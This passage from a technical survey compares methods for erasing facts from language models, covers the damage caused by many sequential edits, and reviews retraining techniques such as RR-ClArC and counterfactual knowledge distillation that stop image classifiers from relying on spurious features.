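The neuron method sets a selected neuron's whole column of $W$ to zero. Chen and colleagues' own method, FeatureErase, starts from a selected latent's direction in the MLP's activations. It finds the entries of this direction above a threshold and sets only particular weights in the corresponding columns to zero. They call this way of getting from latents to weights preliminary and suboptimal.

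| Model and method | Private questions failed | Reworded private questions failed | Unrelated questions failed | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, FeatureErase | 81% | 77% | 40% | 0.128 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 62% | 25% | 81% | 0.366 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FeatureErase | 70% | 67% | 35% | 0.082 |
| Gemma-2-9B, neurons | 58% | 20% | 80% | 0.234 |

FeatureErase did better than neuron erasure on every measure. After neuron erasure, both models failed more often on unrelated questions than on the private ones, so the method is hardly specific to the private facts. FeatureErase is not ready for practical use either, because Gemma-2-2B still answered 19% of the private questions after the edit and failed on 40% of the unrelated ones, some of which it may have failed on before.

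The private facts were also new to the models, which may store recently added facts differently from those learned in their original training. FeatureErase can delete a fact but not replace it, and it requires an SAE trained on the MLP layers.

### Telling mixed facts from redundant storage

An edit can fail because the selected neurons are used for several facts, in which case it needs a finer target, such as a direction or latent that separates the facts. It can also fail if the model stores the fact elsewhere too and the target doesn't include those other copies.

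A developer can tell these cases apart with the single and paired ablations described earlier if they also measure other facts. Suppose the attribution selected location A, and location B may hold a second copy. The invented numbers below are probabilities of the correct answer.

| Ablated | Mixed: target fact | Mixed: other fact | Redundant: target fact | Redundant: other fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
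| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

In the mixed case, ablating A also damages the other fact, and ablating B as well has almost no further effect. In the redundant case, ablating either one alone has little effect, but ablating both removes the target fact. The interaction $M_{AB} - M_A - M_B$ is 0 in the mixed case and −0.71 in the redundant case. Both problems can occur at once, so that the joint ablation removes the target fact and also damages others.

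A random location of the same size as B can serve as the control, but B is harder to find. If either A or B alone is enough for the model to answer, both get low knowledge-neuron scores. The developer can ablate A first and then recalculate the scores, because B should score higher once the model depends on it.

The neuron results on private facts seem to reflect both mixing and redundancy. Mixing would explain the damage to answers on unrelated questions. Reworded questions still retrieve the facts, which suggests that the model can reach them through other neurons, though only joint ablations could confirm this. Hase and colleagues' successful edits across many layers are not evidence of redundancy, because an edit can override the old answer from a layer that never stored it.

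An edit may also suppress a word instead of a fact. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for this with other contexts that require the same word. If erasing the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland also stops the model from naming Dublin as James Joyce's birthplace, the edit has removed too much.

### Side effects of many edits

Developers who maintain a model would need to make many edits, and tests of the edited facts can miss the damage these edits cause. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three combinations, the model's score fell to chance level on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, even though every edit succeeded and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no apparent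 damage.

MMLU can miss damage too. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passages that contradicted unedited facts it remembered, then measured how strongly it preferred its own answer. After 1,000 cautious edits with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, the MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. But the strength of the preference varied 36% less from fact to fact, which Anand interprets as a loss of the ability to decide which documents to believe.

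MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, scored 0.102 on Anand's measure of this harm while MMLU accuracy was still 60.5%. Random changes to the weights scored only 0.088, even when they cut MMLU accuracy from 62.8% to 37.3%. A general loss of ability therefore doesn't explain the harm.

Other recent results come mostly from researchers promoting their own methods. In *ManiEdit* (2026), the methods AnyEdit and RECT reduced the same Qwen model's accuracy on three language tasks to near zero after 100 edits, and MOSE did so by 500. But *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, reports that it preserves general abilities. The kind of edit may explain the difference, since *ManiEdit* inserted free text and the MOSE experiments used structured facts. *FisherEdit* (2026) also finds that RECT lowers accuracy, in this case on programming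 and science questions. The developers of two competing methods have therefore both found damage from RECT, which is better evidence than either group's claim that its own method avoids such damage.

Two studies look for the cause. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that edits gradually disrupt the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly, and that the models' general abilities decline as this happens. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead emphasises directions in which the activations normally vary little, where a small change to the weights can have a large effect compared with the usual signal. The two explanations are compatible,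 because one concerns weights and the other activations. Neither depends on choosing the wrong neurons or layer, so better attribution alone would not prevent this damage.

Developers should also retest their earlier edits, which are exposed to the most interference according to Hu and colleagues' formula. *Output Vector Editing* includes such a test, applying the same 100 edits to the model OLMo-7B in three orders and rechecking the earlier ones after 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits. Varying the order helps show whether an edit fails because of its position in the sequence or because that fact is hard to change.

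## Retraining a model against its own explanations

Retraining lets a developer change what a model relies on without first finding the neurons or layers responsible. The developer still has to identify the feature the model should avoid, and can do so by marking a region of the input, specifying a direction in the activations, or adding examples in which the spurious feature no longer matches the label.

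### Penalising relevance inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty on explanations to the usual training loss. The developer supplies a mask in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class, the loss is

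$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \; + \; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term penalises the gradient inside the mask. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients outside it, because even a good model can have small gradients on relevant inputs when an example is far from the decision boundary.

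With two classes, the gradient in the penalty equals $(1 - 2p)\,\partial z / \partial x_{nd}$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class and $z$ is the difference between the two class scores. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1 - 2p$ is −0.98, so the penalty is almost at full strength on confident predictions. A penalty on the gradient of $p$ would nearly vanish there, because its factor is $p(1-p)$, about 0.01.

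Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but only 55% on the test set, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the network was trained with a mask marking the squares, its test accuracy returned to 96%.

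The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by maximising accuracy on validation data, because a model that uses the squares will score well if those data contain them too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

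A small penalty also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the marked region. An input with a gradient of zero can still affect the output when it changes by a larger amount, as in the one-input network $F_C$ described earlier. A network could likewise learn an output that is flat around each shade of grey in the training data but still differs between shades. Random shades in the test pictures would reveal this dependence.

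#### Learning from a user's corrections

Explanatory interactive learning repeats this kind of correction in a loop. The model makes a prediction and explains it, a user marks what is wrong with the explanation, and the developer retrains the model with that feedback. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six such methods. One test used pictures of clothing with grey squares in the corners. Ordinary training reached 58.3% test accuracy, and adding the penalty of Ross and colleagues raised this to 89.4%, about the same as training on pictures without the squares.

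HINT, a method that rewards relevance on the garment, stayed at 58.2%. This is plausible because a model can use both the garment and the square. CounterExamples, which adds corrected copies of the pictures to the training data, reached 87.7% without a penalty on explanations.

Improving a model's explanations did not always improve its predictions. On pictures of skin lesions, the penalty halved the share of the marked region that gradient maps highlighted, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 88.4% to 88.1%.

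### Why one explanation can improve more than others

If training penalises one type of explanation, it is no longer an independent check on the result. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, retrained networks on Decoy MNIST with three penalties. One used gradients and another used GradCAM, which builds a heatmap from the channels of a convolutional layer. The third used influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. The researchers then measured how much of the grey square each of four explanation methods highlighted.

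| Explanation used for checking | No penalty | Gradient penalty | GradCAM penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |

The gradient penalty removed the square from gradient maps and the closely related integrated gradients, but GradCAM and LIME still highlighted part of it. Training with several penalties at once lowered more of the scores, although LIME's score never fell below 27.9%.

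Friedrich and colleagues take the remaining scores as a sign that the networks still rely on the square, but they also question the explainers' reliability. The accuracy supports their doubt about the explainers. The network with the gradient penalty did as well as one trained without squares, at 98.8%, so it can hardly have depended much on the shade. LIME may highlight the square for other reasons, just as heatmaps highlighted watermarks in networks trained without watermarks. A developer should therefore test the retrained model directly by changing the shade of the square.

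### When the features share pixels

A mask is useful only if some region contains the spurious feature and not the valid one. The grey squares meet this condition, and Friedrich and colleagues deliberately chose data with spatially separable features for their comparison. An object's size, its colour and the staining of a tissue sample do not occupy a separate region.

Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Let $s$ be a valid feature, such as a shape that makes the first pixel brighter than the second, and let $c$ be a colour cast that changes both pixels equally:

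$$x_1 = s + c, \qquad x_2 = -s + c$$

A model with weights $(1, -1)$ has the output $2s$ and uses only the shape. A model with weights $(1, 1)$ has the output $2c$ and uses only the cast. If the penalty uses the gradient of the output, it is 1 for either model when one pixel is masked and 2 when both pixels are. Since every mask gives the same penalty to the right model and the wrong one, adjusting $\lambda_1$ can't help.

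Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, met this problem in microscope pictures of rat ovaries. The task was to distinguish resting ("primordial") follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. LRP heatmaps suggested that the model did not use the layers, but didn't show what it used instead. When the researchers generated altered pictures that changed the prediction, the follicles changed size. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size helps predict the class but doesn't define it. The altered pictures came from a separate classifier trained on cropped follicles, so they don't prove that the original model used size.

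### Penalising a concept direction

In the two-pixel example, the models differ in how they respond when both pixels change together. A penalty on the response along the direction $(1, 1)$ is $(1 - 1)^2 = 0$ for the model that uses the shape and $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$ for the one that uses the cast.

RR-ClArC applies this idea to a hidden layer and uses a concept activation vector (CAV) as the direction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give its loss as

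$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \Big( v \cdot \nabla_a \big[ m \cdot f(a) \big] \Big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, $v$ is the CAV, $a$ is the layer's activations, and $f(a)$ contains the class scores that the rest of the model calculates from them. The vector $m$ has one weight per class. Setting a weight to zero exempts that class, which is useful if the concept is legitimate evidence there. P-ClArC can't make this distinction. The developers of RR-ClArC also found that choosing the entries of $m$ at random from −1 and 1 improved the results.

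A badly fitted CAV makes the penalty act on the wrong feature. Suppose $s$ and $c$ are each −1 or 1 and agree in 98% of pictures. If a developer subtracts the average picture without the cast from the average picture with it, the result points along $(1.96, 0.04)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, because the shape nearly always changes with the cast. The penalty is then 3.69 for the model that uses the shape and 4 for the one that uses the cast. It is zero for the weights $(0.04, -1.96)$, whose output is $2s - 1.92c$, so training would push the model to use the cast in reverse.

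Fitting the CAV on pictures of a single class avoids this error, because the shape is then the same with and without the cast. Delzer and Bender do this, but strong imbalance leaves few pictures to fit it on. In most of their experiments, only eight training pictures in a class had the unusual value of the spurious feature. If most of the eight happen to share some other property, the CAV will include that property too.

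### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs neither a mask nor a direction. It generates altered pictures, asks a teacher to judge them, and adds some of them to the training data. The original version kept every altered picture, while Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, keep only those that expose an error. Their version works as follows:

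1. For each picture, an image generator makes the smallest realistic change that flips the model's prediction. The result is called a counterfactual.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the valid feature has changed.
3. If it has, the counterfactual is "true", and the method discards it. If only something else has changed, the counterfactual is "false", and it goes into the training data with the original picture's label.
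4. The developer retrains the model on the enlarged data and can repeat the procedure with the new model.

A picture with $s = -1$ and $c = -1$ has pixels $(-2, 0)$, and the model that uses only the cast outputs −2 for it. The smallest change that raises the output to 1 is to add 1.5 to both pixels, which gives $(-0.5, 1.5)$. The cast is now $c = 0.5$, but the shape is still $s = -1$, so the teacher keeps the old label. This adds an example in which shape and cast have opposite signs, a kind the training data lacked.

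The gradient is 1 for both pixels, so a heatmap would not show whether the model uses shape or cast. A picture changed along that gradient shows a different cast, so no one had to divide the pixels' relevance between the two features. A teacher who knows what a valid change looks like can correct the model without knowing the spurious feature in advance.

#### The generator

The separation problem can return in the generator. If the model has weights $(1, 0)$, it outputs $s + c$. For the same starting picture, the smallest change that raises the output to 1 changes the pixels to $(1, 0)$, which makes $s$ and $c$ both 0.5. A teacher would correctly say that the shape has changed, the method would discard the picture, and the model would keep using the cast.

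Bender and colleagues therefore use a generator called SCE, which is designed to change one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals for the same picture, it blocks changes it has already used. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, keeps the results realistic. Without the diffusion model, the smallest change would often be a faint noise pattern that changes the model's prediction but gives the teacher no useful information.

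In their experiments, whether CFKD worked depended on the generator. The table shows the average accuracy over four groups of test pictures, defined by the class and the value of the spurious feature. A model that uses only the spurious feature scores about 50%. The data sets are described below.

| Data set | Original model | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
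| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

On Camelyon17, two of the generators made the model worse. A developer with a new problem would not have these test results and would have to judge the generator by its pictures.

#### The teacher

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the Squares data, with a weaker spurious correlation than in the table. A person, a rule based on masks of the valid feature, and a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation all improved the original model. A teacher that answered at random reduced the original model to guessing, so the improvement came from the judgments and not merely from extra pictures.

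Most of their experiments use the second model as the teacher. This makes large tests possible, but a developer normally wouldn't have such a model. Bender and colleagues noted in 2023 that anyone with data good enough to train such a teacher should train the actual model on that data. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 pictures, as in the 2026 study, a human teacher would have to judge 4,000 pairs in a single round. The judgments would also be less accurate where the valid feature is hard to see, as in tissue samples.

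### Accuracy under strong imbalance

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC with two methods that don't use explanations but need group labels, which give both the class and the spurious feature. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on data with the same number of pictures from each group. Group DRO trains the whole model and gives more weight to groups with high loss. They used all five methods to correct the same ResNet-18 networks.

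| Data set | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Staining, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the follicle resting or growing? | Size |

For the first four data sets, they used 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of pictures, and each of the two rare groups makes up 1% of the data. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other 98 to 2, so there is one rare group. Follicles has 1,507 pictures with a natural imbalance, and its smallest group makes up 7.8%.

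The table gives average group accuracy in percent on test pictures. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Data set | Original | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
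| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases. It was also the only method that clearly helped on the Blond data, where gender is a combination of many visible traits and may not have a single direction. But CFKD failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals and could not find out why CFKD had failed.

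The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using pictures that the model hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse 32 training pictures. The model usually classified these perfectly already, so there was little left to learn from them. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures, it came within 1.2 points of CFKD, a difference too small to interpret. If the roughly 150 test pictures had the same proportions as the full data, the smallest group would contain about 12, and one more correct answer in that group would raise the average by 2 points.

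Bender and colleagues argue that such comparisons put CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods receive perfect group labels. However, CFKD received a teacher trained on balanced data, which a developer would also lack. The results show what each method can do with this help, but are less useful for choosing a method when such help is unavailable.

The two studies also do not confirm each other independently. Sidney Bender, who helped devise CFKD, and Ole Delzer co-wrote both. The correlation of 0.96 in the 2025 paper is the same imbalance as the 98-to-2 split, and that paper's five CFKD scores match the 2026 results to the decimal. The 2026 study therefore adds the asymmetric versions and the tests of label quality, but probably not a second measurement of the original results. Delzer and Bender write that, to their knowledge, existing independent benchmarks did not yet include CFKD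 or RR-ClArC.

The 2025 paper also reports that CFKD still works when the spurious feature matches the class in every training picture. DFR and Group DRO can't be used in that case, because two groups are empty. The gain was smaller for a classifier built on UNI, a large model already trained on tissue pictures. CFKD raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for DFR.

### Recovering group labels with SpRAy

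Developers rarely have labels for a spurious feature they have just discovered. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. Clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heatmaps and drew the clusters by hand. Even then, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares. On the symmetric Smiling data, it placed 30 pictures in one of the rare groups, but only 20% belonged there. It failed on both versions of Blond, on asymmetric Smiling and on symmetric Camelyon17. Some of its clusters followed other features, such as a black bar across a few tissue samples or the background colour behind a face. These may have been real spurious features in the small training sets, but not the ones the researchers wanted to correct.

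| Data set | Original | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

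On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels did worse than the original model. Label errors don't explain all the differences, because on symmetric Squares the result changed by 7 points even though the labels were nearly identical to the true ones. The researchers knew which feature they were looking for, so a developer without that knowledge would probably get poorer labels.

### Choosing a model with two validation pictures

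Much of this instability came from how the researchers selected the final model. For every method except CFKD, they chose the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. In most data sets, each rare group had only two validation pictures, so one of these pictures could change the average by 12.5 points. In a symmetric data set, a model that is right on half of all rare pictures has a one-in-16 chance of getting all four rare validation pictures right, if its errors are independent, so among hundreds of settings some will score very well by luck.

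RR-ClArC is especially vulnerable to this because its results depend strongly on the layer, the type of CAV and the penalty strength, for which Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million. On the symmetric Smiling data with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 models with the best validation scores nearly matched the best result with true labels. The CAV was therefore good enough for a successful correction, but a different model was selected because some validation pictures were mislabelled.

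P-ClArC had the same problem on a smaller scale. For Follicles, validation favoured a CAV made from classifier weights, which reached 76.6% in the test, while a Pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that looked good by accident.

CFKD instead uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation pictures that the teacher accepts as true. This requires no group labels, and it should rise as the model relies more on the valid feature. But it can detect only errors that show up in the generator's counterfactuals. In the two-pixel example, the model with the output $s + c$ would get a perfect score on the picture described above, because the shape changes along with the cast. A direct test that changes only the cast would detect the model's reliance on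 it.
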